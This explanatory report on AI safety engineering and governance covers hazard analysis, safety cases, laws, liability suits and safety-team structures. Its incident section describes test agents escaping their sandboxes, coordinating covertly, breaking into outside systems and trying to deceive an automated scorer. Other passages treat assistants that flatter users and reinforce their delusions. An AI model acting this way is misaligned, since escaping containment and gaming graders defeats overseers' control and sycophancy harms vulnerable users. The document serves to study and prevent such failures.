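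The Australian government has written much of this into a technical standard for its own agencies. *Design*, the chapter on the early stages, says that an agency should consider malfunctions and harms, and choose its measures of performance and reliability, while the system is still being planned. Choosing the measures early is sensible, because a team that already has its test results can easily persuade itself to set a pass mark just below them. *Statement 11* of the standard requires agencies to analyse harms and to design the system so that it avoids their sources, detects them, filters inputs and outputs, logs faults and can disengage safely. The standard lists avoiding the sources first but, unlike ISO 12100, does not require agencies to try that before using filters.

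Retiring a system carries risks, even though it looks like the easy stage. Undeclared programs may still rely on the model's output and break when it is shut down. A person who has talked to one assistant every night for a year may be upset when it is replaced. The weights are still worth stealing after the product has closed.

### What companies promised on child safety, and what they reported

In April 2024 ten companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, agreed to principles for addressing AI-generated child sexual abuse material at every stage of their systems' lives. Thorn (2024), a non-profit that builds child-protection technology, drew up the principles with another non-profit, All Tech Is Human, and some of the companies. Invoke, an image-generation firm, signed that July.

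The commitments are grouped under the headings *develop*, *deploy* and *maintain*. Under *develop*, the companies agree to keep abuse material out of their training data, test whether their models can produce it, and make generated images traceable. Under *deploy*, they agree to assess models before hosting them, block abusive requests, and give users a way to report abuse. *Maintain* covers later work, such as removing "nudifying" services from platforms and search results and keeping protections effective as misuse changes.

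Most of these are added safeguards, but the data commitment is a design measure. Besides deleting illegal images, the signatories promised to address training sets that contain both innocent pictures of children and adult pornography, because a model trained on both can combine them to produce abusive images even if its training data included none. Metaphysic, which makes video for film studios, told Thorn that it separates sexual content from depictions of children before training. It said that its detector for sexual content is around 95 percent accurate and that its tools for estimating age are less accurate.

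Thorn's *Annual Progress Report* (2025) covers the first year. Google said that in 2025 it had found abuse material in datasets it was preparing for training and had reported it to the American clearing house. It had also written more than 19,000 test prompts and evaluated over 700,000 answers during 2024. Anthropic's models did not produce images during this period. The company had tested all its models for abusive output but was still setting up a check of its training data against lists of known abuse images. Meta said it faced a legal obstacle because American law forbids anyone to create this material, even to test a safety system.

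Thorn did not audit any of these statements. It offered to compare each company's actions with its promises, but companies could decline. The chapter on development includes these comparisons for Civitai, Invoke, Metaphysic and Mistral AI, but not for Anthropic, Google, Meta or OpenAI. Readers can therefore learn that Metaphysic had not yet made red teaming a regular practice, but not whether the largest signatories had gaps too. Making the comparison optional can make companies that accept it look worse than those that decline.

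Mistral AI's entry also shows how a condition for moving to the next stage can measure the wrong thing. The company reported that it had audited 100 percent of its datasets for abuse material. It explained in a footnote that the figure refers to its filter for nudity and other adult content, and that exploitative pictures of children don't always contain nudity. A data team could meet the condition "every dataset has gone through the filter" and still leave abuse material in the data, so the condition should limit how much harmful material a separate check may find.

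In its own review of the year, Thorn counted hundreds of thousands of blocked attempts and hundreds of abusive models removed from platforms, and concluded that the approach is effective when companies apply it rigorously. The counts are weak evidence for that. A company may block more attempts because its filter improved or because more people are trying, and neither count measures how much abuse material people went on to make elsewhere. Thorn's list of gaps is more useful. Generic adult-content filters miss abuse material, users can strip simple labels from images, and companies had no meaningful protection yet against people who use agents to build nudifying tools or automate sexual blackmail. The last gap opened after the companies signed, as agents improved, and the *maintain* commitments are meant to catch such changes.

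### Hazard analysis, with one example

Child protection workers knew about abusive images long before generative AI, but other hazards arise from the way a system and a person affect each other over hours or weeks, and developers need a method to find those. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed one called System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). Older methods mostly start from a part that breaks and trace what follows. Leveson had noticed that many accidents happen while every part is working as designed, because nothing in the system as a whole keeps a dangerous process under control. Language models fit this pattern well, since a model that flatters its user is doing what its training rewarded.

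A man who has hardly slept for a week might begin to suspect that his neighbours are sending him messages through the radio, and discuss this with a general assistant for hours at a time.

The analysts begin with the *losses*, the outcomes they want to prevent. The man might injure himself or a neighbour, or lose his job. Then they name the *hazard*, which in STPA is a state of the system that leads to a loss if circumstances are bad enough. This is narrower than ISO's "potential source of harm". Leveson narrowed it so that engineers would concentrate on what they can control. The hazard here is that the assistant keeps strengthening a false belief that is harming the man, because the developer has some control over that but none over his insomnia.

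Next they draw the *control structure*, a diagram of who acts on whom and what feedback each receives. The developer acts on the model through training, and the model acts on the man through its replies. His messages and thumbs-up ratings are the feedback. The diagram already shows a fault. The man is relieved that somebody believes him, so he gives high ratings to replies that agree with him, and a developer that trains on those ratings counts the hazard as a success. The diagram also leaves out his sister, who can see that he is ill.

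The analysts then look for *unsafe actions*. STPA gives them four ways in which any action can be unsafe:

- The system does something it shouldn't. The assistant tells the man that the pattern in the broadcasts is real.
- It fails to do something it should. It never suggests that he talk to someone he trusts.
- It acts too early, too late or in the wrong order. It contradicts him flatly in its first reply, and he closes the app without telling anybody else.
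- It stops too soon or goes on too long. It responds carefully twice, and gives in when he pushes back a third time.

For each of these, they ask how it could happen. Perhaps the training scores favoured agreement. Perhaps the training conversations were all short, so the model has hardly any practice with conversations that run to two hundred messages. Or perhaps a monitoring program flagged the conversation at three in the morning, when nobody was on duty.

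The analysts use these causes to draft a *requirement*, and the developer should involve clinicians in writing it. The assistant must not supply new support for a belief of this kind when the user seems to be in distress, and this must hold as firmly late in a conversation as at the start. A requirement to correct false beliefs would fail when, for example, a woman writes that her former husband is tracking her phone, because she may well be right and the assistant has no means of checking. Under the first requirement, the assistant can take her seriously and tell her how to check her phone, without confirming that he is tracking it.

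The *design measure* is to stop scoring such conversations by approval ratings, and to train on long ones in which the better reply stays kind without giving in. The developer may also add a safeguard, such as a second model that reads the whole conversation rather than only the latest message.

For the *test*, another model plays the man through 200 messages and several sessions, and clinicians grade the replies. The developer has to set the *release condition* before seeing the results. One possible condition is that the assistant fails in no more than five of 1,000 simulated conversations and does no worse in the last 20 messages than in the first 20. Since simulated people are a poor substitute for real ones, the developer could then offer the assistant to a small group and widen access in steps, much as drug companies run trials.

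After release, the developer needs a *monitoring signal*, such as the share of very long conversations in which the assistant agrees with the user more and more. Monitoring takes away some of users' privacy, because the conversations that most need watching are also the most intimate. Counting patterns automatically, without letting staff read the text, protects more of that privacy but makes the signal cruder.

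Suppose the signal rises three months after release, mostly among people who asked for help with a novel. The man has turned his neighbours into characters, and the assistant is helping him with the plot. The team starts the *revision* by adding a new hazard to the hazard analysis, that the assistant mistakes a belief for fiction. It then adds conversations of this type to the test and changes the training data for the next version. In the meantime, the second model can monitor for these conversations.

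STPA gives no probabilities, so a developer can't use it to decide which of 50 unsafe actions to deal with first. It also finds only what the participants can think of, though the four questions help. The more serious difficulty with AI comes later, when the developer tries to meet the requirements. Aircraft engineers can turn a requirement into a rule that the software follows, but an AI developer can only train a model towards the requirement and test how close it came, so safety depends much more on the test.

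### Safety cases and what they are for

A safety case sets out why evidence of this sort is good enough. The British nuclear industry formally adopted the practice in 1965, and other industries followed. The writer starts with a claim, divides it into smaller claims and supports each with an argument and evidence. For the assistant, the claim might be that it doesn't strengthen harmful false beliefs in long conversations. The test results are evidence, and the writer has to explain why 1,000 conversations with a simulated man are a useful guide to conversations with real people.

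*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that developers should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since included safety cases in their safety policies, and the UK AI Security Institute has worked on templates. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), Feakins, Habli and Morgan, three specialists at the University of York, say they think this work has left out most of what makes safety cases useful. They object that AI developers usually write a safety case to justify a release, after they have finished the model, tested it and found no unacceptable behaviour. In other industries, work on the case begins with development and continues until decommissioning, so it can still change the design. They give the example of aircraft, which are safe to fly because of decisions that engineers made throughout development,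 "not because when planes are tested they do not crash."

They also found weak spots in the arguments. In one published template, no argument connects the evidence to the claim that a system poses no risk of a new type of cyberattack. Engineers call the result of such habits *paper safety*, meaning a document that confirms a decision somebody has already made.

The aircraft comparison is a little unfair to AI developers. An engine designer can calculate how a thicker blade will behave, whereas a developer that changes its training data often learns the effect only after training. An AI safety case will therefore depend more on tests of the finished model than an engine's does. But that makes the record of earlier decisions more valuable, since a tester who knows that the developer trained on approval ratings will look for flattery. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* moves past the early stages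 too quickly in its worked example on weapons knowledge. It assumes that a developer can't completely remove the knowledge from the pretraining data, and goes on to training with human feedback and to guardrails. The filtered models of O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the developer could have achieved a good deal at the data stage first.

Feakins and colleagues also ask which harms belong in a safety case. One influential framework includes only catastrophes, with thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. It leaves out the man with the radio, but a model that has learned to please people at the expense of the truth could cause much greater harm once it has more responsibility. A developer that records this fault early in a hazard log can address it before it causes a catastrophe.

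Some risk always remains, and in British practice a named *risk owner* decides whether to accept it. The owner must first reduce it until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", meaning that further effort would be grossly disproportionate to the gain. Feakins and colleagues hope that this rule will help with possible catastrophes, where the harm would be so large that even a tiny probability of it seems to rule out any release. But the rule mostly leaves that decision to the risk owner, who in an AI company is likely to be an executive with a product to launch.

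Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, has criticised safety cases more fundamentally. He thinks they encourage bad reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Researchers at York reply that a proper safety case is itself a way of collecting evidence about risk throughout development. That answers his criticism only if developers begin the case early, while its conclusion is still open, because once a release date is set, the author of the case knows which conclusion the company hopes for.

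### The Hugging Face incident

A safety case for release doesn't cover the months before release, when a model already exists and may have tools. In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could break into software. The models ran as agents in what OpenAI believed were isolated test environments. They got out and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had never planned to release the model that did most of this.

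METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, worked with Greenblatt on OpenAI's premises to investigate the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents took part in the attack. The agents' main aim seems to have been to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could deceive it.

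OpenAI wrongly assumed that the agents were isolated from the outside world because they had no direct connection to the internet. But the agents could reach shared internal services that had routes out. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* acknowledges that the restriction "proved insufficient" under those conditions. The shared services also broke the separation between agents.

The test itself was a second hazard. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the test's 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and that 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed with one another were among those 198. METR found that the agents that looked for ways to cheat had usually received a task that was unintentionally impossible. The agents had no safe way to give up, and OpenAI had allowed some of them far more reasoning than its customers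 can buy. An analyst working through STPA's fourth question, about actions that go on too long, might have caught this hazard before the test began.

OpenAI had also given its internal tests less protection than its products. It had a reason to leave out filters that block hacking, because they would have kept it from measuring the most its models could do. But when a developer removes one protection for a good reason, the others become more important, and here several were missing at once. OpenAI later found that the instructions and software around its commercial product can make models more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure in the same test. The internal tests also lacked OpenAI's monitors for *chain of thought*, the working notes that a model writes before it acts. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* makes a similar distinction, covering models that the company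 has deployed externally but internal ones only "in some cases".

According to OpenAI, its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. That estimate may be generous, because the company had since used lessons from the incident to improve the monitors. Staff would also have had to act on the alerts. In late May an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and also saw forbidden internet access. In early July heavy agent activity brought down a shared service. Staff opened a security incident, rebuilt the service and resumed the tests, but the leaders of that response didn't know what the May finding meant. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several such signs that the company missed or failed to act on. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July,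 and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later.

In the table of stages, the failure began in training. OpenAI's later review of one training run behind the main model found that agents increasingly probed the systems around them, and that the scoring rewarded some of them for it. A training lead whose stopping conditions included an unexplained rise in forbidden behaviour would have had grounds to stop the run. The May observation had no owner who could connect it with the July outage. The tests restarted once the service was working again, with no condition about the agents.

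OpenAI is removing routes out of its research computers and placing independent barriers around the rest, so that a single failure shouldn't open a way out. In training, it now rewards models for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping. Both are design measures, the first for the wider system and the second for the model's tendencies. As an added safeguard, OpenAI requires chain-of-thought monitoring whenever models at or above the level of GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. After the most severe alerts, staff should pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

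No outside group has yet confirmed OpenAI's claim that the changes work. METR's team spent six days on the premises, looked mainly at one week in July and relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts, though it says such agents are often unreliable. Its remit did not include the earlier events in training or the planned remedies. OpenAI has also promised to settle who may stop a run and who may approve a restart. Neither was clear enough when its engineers switched the tests back on in July.

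## What laws, standards and courts require

OpenAI did not promise to settle who may stop a test run until its agents had broken into another company. Lawmakers have begun to require companies to make some decisions of this kind in advance. Some of their rules concern the design of AI systems, and others the people responsible for them. Courts get involved after somebody has been hurt, when a judge or jury has to decide whether the company should have built its product differently.

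### Duties about design

Article 9 of the European Union's AI Act is the closest thing in AI law to the machine designers' order of precedence. It binds providers of *high-risk* systems, which are systems for uses the Act lists, such as sorting job applicants, and AI that serves as a safety component in regulated products such as lifts.

The official text in the European Commission's *Article 9* sets out three steps for managing risk. The provider must first eliminate or reduce risks through design and development "in as far as technically feasible". It must then add mitigation and control measures, where appropriate, for risks it can't eliminate. Finally, it must give *deployers*, the organisations that use the system, information and, where appropriate, training.

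ISO 12100 lets a designer move to the next step when a better design isn't practicable, and cost plays some part in that judgment. The first step of the AI rule is stricter as written, because "technically feasible" doesn't obviously allow for cost. The rule is more lenient about the risk that remains. An earlier draft would have made providers reduce risks as far as possible, but the final text requires the remaining risk to be "judged to be acceptable". For most of the listed uses, the provider makes that judgment without an outside inspector.

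Whether Article 9 applies also depends on whether the product is on the list of high-risk uses. A tutoring app that marks pupils' work and uses the marks to choose their next lesson is high-risk, because the list includes the evaluation of learning. An app that only explains fractions probably isn't, and neither is an ordinary companion chatbot, even if its users are lonely. Article 9 would therefore not protect the man who thinks his neighbours are talking to him through the radio.

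Providers don't have to comply yet. The duties were due to start in August 2026 for the listed uses, but the technical standards for meeting them were late. The EU's Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, moved the start to 2 December 2027 for those uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports the new dates.

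Australia's rule already applies, but it is much softer. The Australian Government's *Online Safety (Basic Online Safety Expectations) Amendment Determination 2024* (2024) took effect on 31 May 2024 and covers online services that use or enable generative AI. Their providers should take reasonable steps to build safety measures into the "design, implementation and maintenance" of those features. The examples include both design measures, such as keeping unlawful or harmful material out of training data, and added safeguards, such as blocking prompts that would generate such material, without ranking one above the other.

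These are expectations, so nobody can take a provider to court just for falling short of them. The eSafety Commissioner can demand a report on how a provider meets them, seek a penalty if the provider doesn't respond, and publish a finding that it fell short. The determination also suggests that providers check whether a business decision, such as laying off night-time moderators, would make the service less safe.

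### Duties about people and responsibility

The same determination suggests having staff to deal with complaints within a reasonable time, but doesn't specify how many or what training they need. European rules are more detailed. Article 17 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to set out the responsibilities of managers and other staff, in proportion to the size of the organisation. For frontier developers, the main text is the Safety and Security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025.

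The Code is voluntary, but since August 2025 the AI Act has required providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce *systemic risks*, meaning large-scale harms that such models could cause. A company can sign the Code to show that it complies. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed. Meta refused and has to show compliance in some other way.

Signatories assign responsibility for these risks at several levels. A committee of the board oversees them. The executives whose work creates them, such as the head of research, manage them from day to day. Another executive supports and monitors that work, and may not also run research or product development. This last rule matters because a person with a launch date is badly placed to decide whether the launch is safe. Somebody, such as the head of internal audit, also has to give the board assurance that the arrangements work.

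The Code also requires companies to give all these people appropriate staff, money, information and computing power. The teams that evaluate models must have both technical skill and knowledge of the field in which the harm would occur, so a team that tests whether a model can help with biological weapons needs someone who understands biology. These resource requirements depend heavily on what counts as "appropriate", though, and the company is the first to decide that.

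California's SB 53 has applied to *large frontier developers* since 1 January 2026. These are companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. Among other things, the framework describes the internal governance that ensures the company carries out its procedures. A company can be fined up to $1 million for a violation.

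If a company writes that a committee of five reviews every release and the committee never meets, the state attorney general can sue. But the company may well have kept its promise even if the committee approves everything after ten minutes. The law doesn't require the committee to include a virologist or have more than five members.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is also binding and now largely follows the Californian model. It gives large developers 72 hours to report a safety incident and creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee them. Illinois went further with SB 315, which requires independent audits of frontier developers. An auditor can interview staff and read minutes, which makes it harder for a company to present an inactive committee as a working one.

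The White House Accord on Super Intelligence covers similar topics but has no legal force. President Trump and the heads of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed it on 29 September 2026. According to the Associated Press, the companies agreed to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but a company that dropped its auditor would face embarrassment and perhaps the president's anger, not a fine.

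### Has federal law displaced the state laws?

Congress had not overridden any of these state laws by 2 December 2026, when *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) still described the states as acting without comprehensive federal legislation.

The Trump administration has tried to limit state laws by other means. An executive order of December 2025 set up a Justice Department task force to challenge them in court. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a proposed statement that federal rules implicitly override conflicting state ones. The privacy group EPIC replied that neither a president nor the commission has that power, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The pressure may still have had some effect. Colorado replaced its AI law with a weaker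 one in May 2026, before any court had ruled on the lawsuits against it by the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI.

A House bill could do more. The original FRONTIER Act would have stopped states from imposing new obligations on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, which make up most of what the three state laws do. In November its Democratic sponsor, Lori Trahan, published an outline that would preserve state laws stricter than the federal one. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that she had not released the full text. Her party takes control of both houses in January, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a report that she may go ahead without her Republican co-sponsor.

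### Design defects in court

A product has a *design defect* when the fault lies in the plan, so that every unit has it. A loose wire in one garden lamp is a manufacturing defect, but a gardener who gets a shock because the whole range runs mains voltage across the lawn can blame the design.

Her lawyer would usually have to identify a safer alternative that the maker could feasibly have used, at a reasonable cost and without spoiling the product. For the lamp, that is the 12-volt version. She would have to prove that the maker was careless in a *negligence* claim, but not under *strict liability*. California also lets a plaintiff argue that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. If she instead argues that the design's risks outweighed its benefits, and shows that the design caused her injury, the maker has to prove that the benefits outweighed the risks.

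The first big court test for chatbots was *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued in a Florida federal court after the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had spent months talking to characters on the companion app Character.AI. In May 2025 the judge let her design-defect claim go ahead. Lawyers disagree about whether that ruling decided that a chatbot is a "product". Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* describes the question as still open, while National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) reads the ruling as treating the app as a product because the claims were about its design features. The second reading is closer to the judge's order, but she issued it early in the case, before anyone had tested the evidence. The parties then settled, so no court decided whether the design was defective.

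*Raine v. OpenAI* is still pending. Matthew and Maria Raine sued in San Francisco in August 2025 after their 16-year-old son Adam died by suicide. Their *First Amended Complaint* brings design-defect claims under both strict liability and negligence. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) explains that they also rely on the ordinary-consumer test. In February 2026 a judge grouped their case with eleven others over Matthew Raine's objection. The Superior Court of California's *Order re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) also paused all twelve until a trial judge took over. The group was still growing in October, according to Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026), and had not yet produced a verdict.

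The safer alternative the Raines propose is to block conversations about self-harm. They argue that OpenAI already blocks requests for copyrighted material and chose not to do the same for these conversations, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). This shows that OpenAI could build a block, but it doesn't show that a block would have been safer, because a chatbot that refuses to talk to a desperate boy may leave him with nobody to talk to.

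A newer case makes a stronger version of the same argument. Bowen Wan, who was 31 and had epilepsy, died after ChatGPT allegedly drew up a plan for her to stop her medication in about 25 days. Her parents' lawyers note that OpenAI's public rulebook for its models doesn't let users override the rule against reproducing copyrighted text, but gives less weight to its guidance on medical advice. International Business Times UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* stresses that the allegations are unproven. Still, a ban on writing schedules for stopping prescribed drugs would be narrow, and easier to defend than a ban on talking about despair.

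Both blocks would be added safeguards by the removal test, since the model underneath stays the same. But the law doesn't separate added safeguards from design, so a chatbot without a block can have a defective design, just as a press without a guard can. The plaintiffs in the coordinated cases also object to design choices in the narrower sense, such as a memory that stores intimate details, humanlike mannerisms, and a tendency to flatter users and keep them talking. OpenAI could remove or tone down several of these and still have a useful assistant.

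### Foreseeable users

In a court filing quoted in Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*, OpenAI blames Adam Raine's death partly on his "misuse" and "unforeseeable use" of ChatGPT. Under product law, a maker is generally liable for misuse it could have foreseen. The designer of a press, for example, has to expect that a worker will reach in to straighten a crooked flap. According to the plaintiffs' lawyers, OpenAI claimed more than 700 million weekly users in August 2025. Among that many people, some will be sixteen and suicidal on any given day. It's hard to see how OpenAI could call such a user unforeseeable, even if its terms forbade what he did.

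The company has a better argument about causation. It says that Adam had thought about suicide for years before he used ChatGPT, and that the chatbot told him to seek help more than 100 times, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). That figure may help OpenAI less than it hopes, because it suggests that the system often detected signs of danger, gave a warning and continued the conversation. Machine designers use warnings as a last resort because people ignore them, and a hundred ignored warnings are a fairly strong sign that something else was needed.

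The courts in *Garcia* and *Raine* have not made a final ruling on which users a developer must design for. For now, developers would be sensible to assume that a jury will expect them to have considered children and people in crisis, including those who break the terms of service.

OpenAI could still win on the more basic question of whether product law applies. *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* (Field, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the company asked a Florida federal court to dismiss three suits over a mass shooting, arguing in part that ChatGPT isn't a product. Courts have recently ruled both ways on other online products. In June a California judge upheld a verdict against Meta and YouTube because there was enough evidence that design features had harmed a young user "regardless of any of the content", according to Mondaq's *What The Social Media Addiction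 Cases Foreshadow For AI Tort Litigation*. Meta expects to win on appeal. But a federal court in New York threw out gambling addiction claims against the betting company DraftKings because product liability there requires a physical injury. Under that rule, the man with the radio couldn't recover anything if the delusion had only made him lose his job.

### What the rules leave to the company

None of these rules sets a minimum size for a safety team. The Code comes closest to requiring a mix of expertise, but a company can satisfy it with two specialists or twenty, as long as it can justify the number. A small firm that builds on someone else's model has hardly any duty to employ a safety specialist unless its product counts as high-risk in Europe.

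The rules on stop authority have a similar gap. Under the Code, a company may go ahead with a model only if it judges the systemic risks acceptable, by criteria it wrote itself. The AI Act requires that the person overseeing a high-risk system be able to interrupt it, for instance with a stop button, but this covers finished systems in use and doesn't give engineers authority to halt a training run. New York's legislature at first passed a version of the RAISE Act that would have forbidden the release of a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the amended law dropped that ban.

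People also disagree about whether governments should be able to halt a company's AI training. Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, criticised a draft federal bill that Anthropic had circulated privately. Under the draft, only the Commerce Secretary could ask for a halt, and would have to convince a single federal court that the danger was imminent. The order would lapse after 45 days. Wiblin accepts that Anthropic has reason to fear giving a hostile administration more discretion, but he would let states keep a power of their own. Anthropic has said it will rewrite the part about state laws. Whether the power is federal or state, officials will often depend on people inside the company to tell them about the danger.

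Critics can fairly object that many of these duties produce paperwork. A company can satisfy SB 53 by describing what it already does, and writing that description takes staff time away from testing the model. At the panel Keith covered, Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, said that inconsistent state rules are especially expensive for smaller businesses. That objection is weaker against SB 53, which doesn't require firms with revenue below $500 million to publish a framework, but it matters for the many state laws without such a threshold.

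Supporters can reply that a written promise gives outsiders something to check. The eight state attorneys general who sued OpenAI in October accuse it mainly of making unfounded claims about safety. Bernard and Hendrix report that one example in the lawsuit is OpenAI's unfulfilled pledge to devote a larger share of its computing power to safety research. No law required the pledge, but OpenAI now has to answer for it in court.

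Companies may conclude from this that they should promise less. They may also write less down, because a hazard analysis that names a danger nobody dealt with is strong evidence for a plaintiff. Mandatory frameworks and audits limit that temptation, but a company can still keep its framework vague, so the reply to the critics is only partly convincing. A written allocation of responsibility would have been worthwhile for OpenAI last summer if it had meant that the May warning reached somebody who could keep the tests switched off in July.

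## How companies organise safety teams

At a large AI company, what outsiders call "the safety team" is usually half a dozen groups with different skills, managers and budgets. This can make it hard to say who should be responsible for a particular piece of safety work.

### Six kinds of safety work

*Alignment* researchers study how training shapes a model's tendencies, and try to make it behave as its developers intend even when nobody is watching. *Dangerous-capability* evaluators measure how much harm a malicious user could do with a model, for instance whether it could guide a novice through making a pathogen. *Safeguards* staff build the filters that block such requests, and investigate customers who keep making them. *Product safety* staff protect ordinary users, including children and people like the man with the radio. *Security* engineers protect the weights and the company's computers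 from thieves and, since the Hugging Face incident, from the company's own models. *Policy* staff write the company's rules and deal with governments.

The safety groups need very different things, which makes it hard for one manager to run them all, though it is possible in theory. An alignment researcher needs access to training runs and many chips, while an investigator needs to read customers' conversations, which most of her colleagues shouldn't see. Some groups' needs can also conflict. For example, evaluators may want a model's filters off when the security engineers want more barriers around it.

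Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of the company's safety goals, divides the work into security, safeguards, alignment and policy, and warns that many goals will need people to coordinate "across reporting lines". The roadmap is mainly about catastrophes. Anthropic deals with other harms through its usage policy and its research on how AI affects society, so the people working on those harms may rarely meet the people working on catastrophic risks.

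When several groups share the work, they can all miss part of it. Anthropic disclosed one such gap in August 2026. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the filters meant to stop its models from helping with biological weapons did not run on contractors' chats from May 2025 until April 2026. Anthropic had been releasing models with these filters since that same May. A gap like this is easy to miss if one group is responsible for building a filter but nobody is responsible for listing everywhere it should run.

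### Where the safety staff sit

Companies place these people in several ways, and most large ones combine a few.

A *central safety team* has its own management, separate from the groups that build models and products. An *embedded specialist* works inside one of those groups and answers to its manager. In a *hub* arrangement, a small central staff sets the methods, and each product group appoints one of its members as a representative, usually in addition to their ordinary job. An *advisory committee* is a panel of senior staff or outsiders who review proposals and make recommendations. A *named responsible officer* is one person accountable for whether the company follows its own safety rules. The *three lines of defence*, common in banking, are the managers responsible for a risk, the staff who oversee them and the auditors who check both.

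| Form | Who does the work | Who pays | Who usually decides | How it typically fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central safety team | Its own specialists | The company's central budget | A senior executive, on the team's advice | The team hears of a project too late to change the design |
| Embedded specialists | A specialist inside each group | The group | The group's manager | The specialist comes to share the group's deadline |
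| Hub with representatives | The representatives, using the hub's methods | The groups pay for the representatives' time, the centre for the hub | The group's manager, with hard cases going to the hub | The representatives have no time for it |
| Advisory committee | Other staff write the papers and the members review them | An executive's budget | Whoever asked for the advice | Management ignores the advice or stops asking |
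| Named responsible officer | Teams elsewhere, who supply the evidence | The company's central budget | The officer, under the chief executive and the board | The signature becomes a formality |
| Three lines of defence | Builders manage the risk, overseers challenge them, auditors check | Each group for its own managers, the centre for overseers and auditors | The executive in charge of the builders | Each line assumes that another has dealt with the problem |

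A product group might want its assistant to remember conversations from one month to the next. Most users would find this useful, but each morning the assistant might remind the man with the radio of the previous night's theory about his neighbours.

A central team may hear about the feature in the tenth week of a twelve-week project, when the engineers have already built the storage and there is only time to add a filter. An embedded specialist can raise design questions in the first week, such as whether the assistant needs to store a user's suspicions about other people at all, but the manager who wants to launch the feature also decides her pay. A representative with four hours a week for safety will work through the hub's checklist, and will catch the problem only if the checklist covers delusions. The advisory committee reads a ten-page summary written by the product group, and nobody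 is obliged to answer the committee's questions. The responsible officer can refuse to sign, but she needs test results from somebody else to know when she should.

It also matters who pays for the specialist. If the product group does, her job is an obvious one to cut when its budget shrinks. When the centre pays instead, the group gets her work for free and may give her every chore loosely related to risk.

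Few people can be involved in a project early and also have a career that doesn't depend on its launch, so a company will often need two people.

### Three lines of defence

In *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022), Jonas Schuett of the Centre for the Governance of AI explains how an AI company could adopt the three lines of defense model used by banks. He writes that the model became popular after the financial crisis of 2007–2008, which was partly caused by failures of risk management. In a 2015 survey of internal auditors in 166 countries, three quarters of those who knew the model said their organisation followed it.

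The first line consists of the people who do the risky work, because they are closest to the risk. In a research lab, it runs from the project leads up to one executive, such as the chief technology officer. Schuett advises against splitting that top responsibility between executives, because that would dilute it. The second line provides expertise the first lacks, and also monitors and challenges it. Schuett would mostly give this work to risk managers and lawyers, with a chief risk officer accountable for the whole process. The third line is internal audit, a unit independent of management that reports to the board. Outside directors need such a unit inside the company because they work part-time and otherwise know mainly what the executives tell them.

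For the memory feature, the product lead would decide how the memory works and be responsible for its hazards. A risk manager would ask for evidence that the assistant behaves well in long conversations, and would raise the matter with the chief risk officer if the evidence was weak. Some months later, an auditor might pick ten launches at random, check whether anybody had run the required tests, and report to the directors.

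Which line a team belongs to depends on its powers, whatever it is called. Schuett puts lawyers in the first line if they are responsible for making sure the company complies, and in the second if they only give opinions. By the same reasoning, an alignment team that trains the model to stop flattering people is in the first line, because it helps build the product. Someone outside the team should check how well the training worked.

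Schuett would also generally keep second-line duties away from technical safety, ethics and policy teams, because in practice they rarely see themselves as responsible for managing risk. This advice is hard for a frontier developer to follow. Schuett himself reports the standard criticism that the second line often lacks the skill to challenge the first. Hardly anyone at an AI company outside the technical safety teams could judge the quality of a test of a model's hacking ability. The company would probably have to borrow people from those teams and tell them plainly that their job had changed.

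Critics also warn that overseers may be too close to the people who earn the profits and pick up their appetite for risk. Overseers may not realise that they see only what the first line chooses to show them. More layers can also create a false sense of security in which, as one pair of critics wrote, "when there are several people in charge—no one really is", and they take more money and time.

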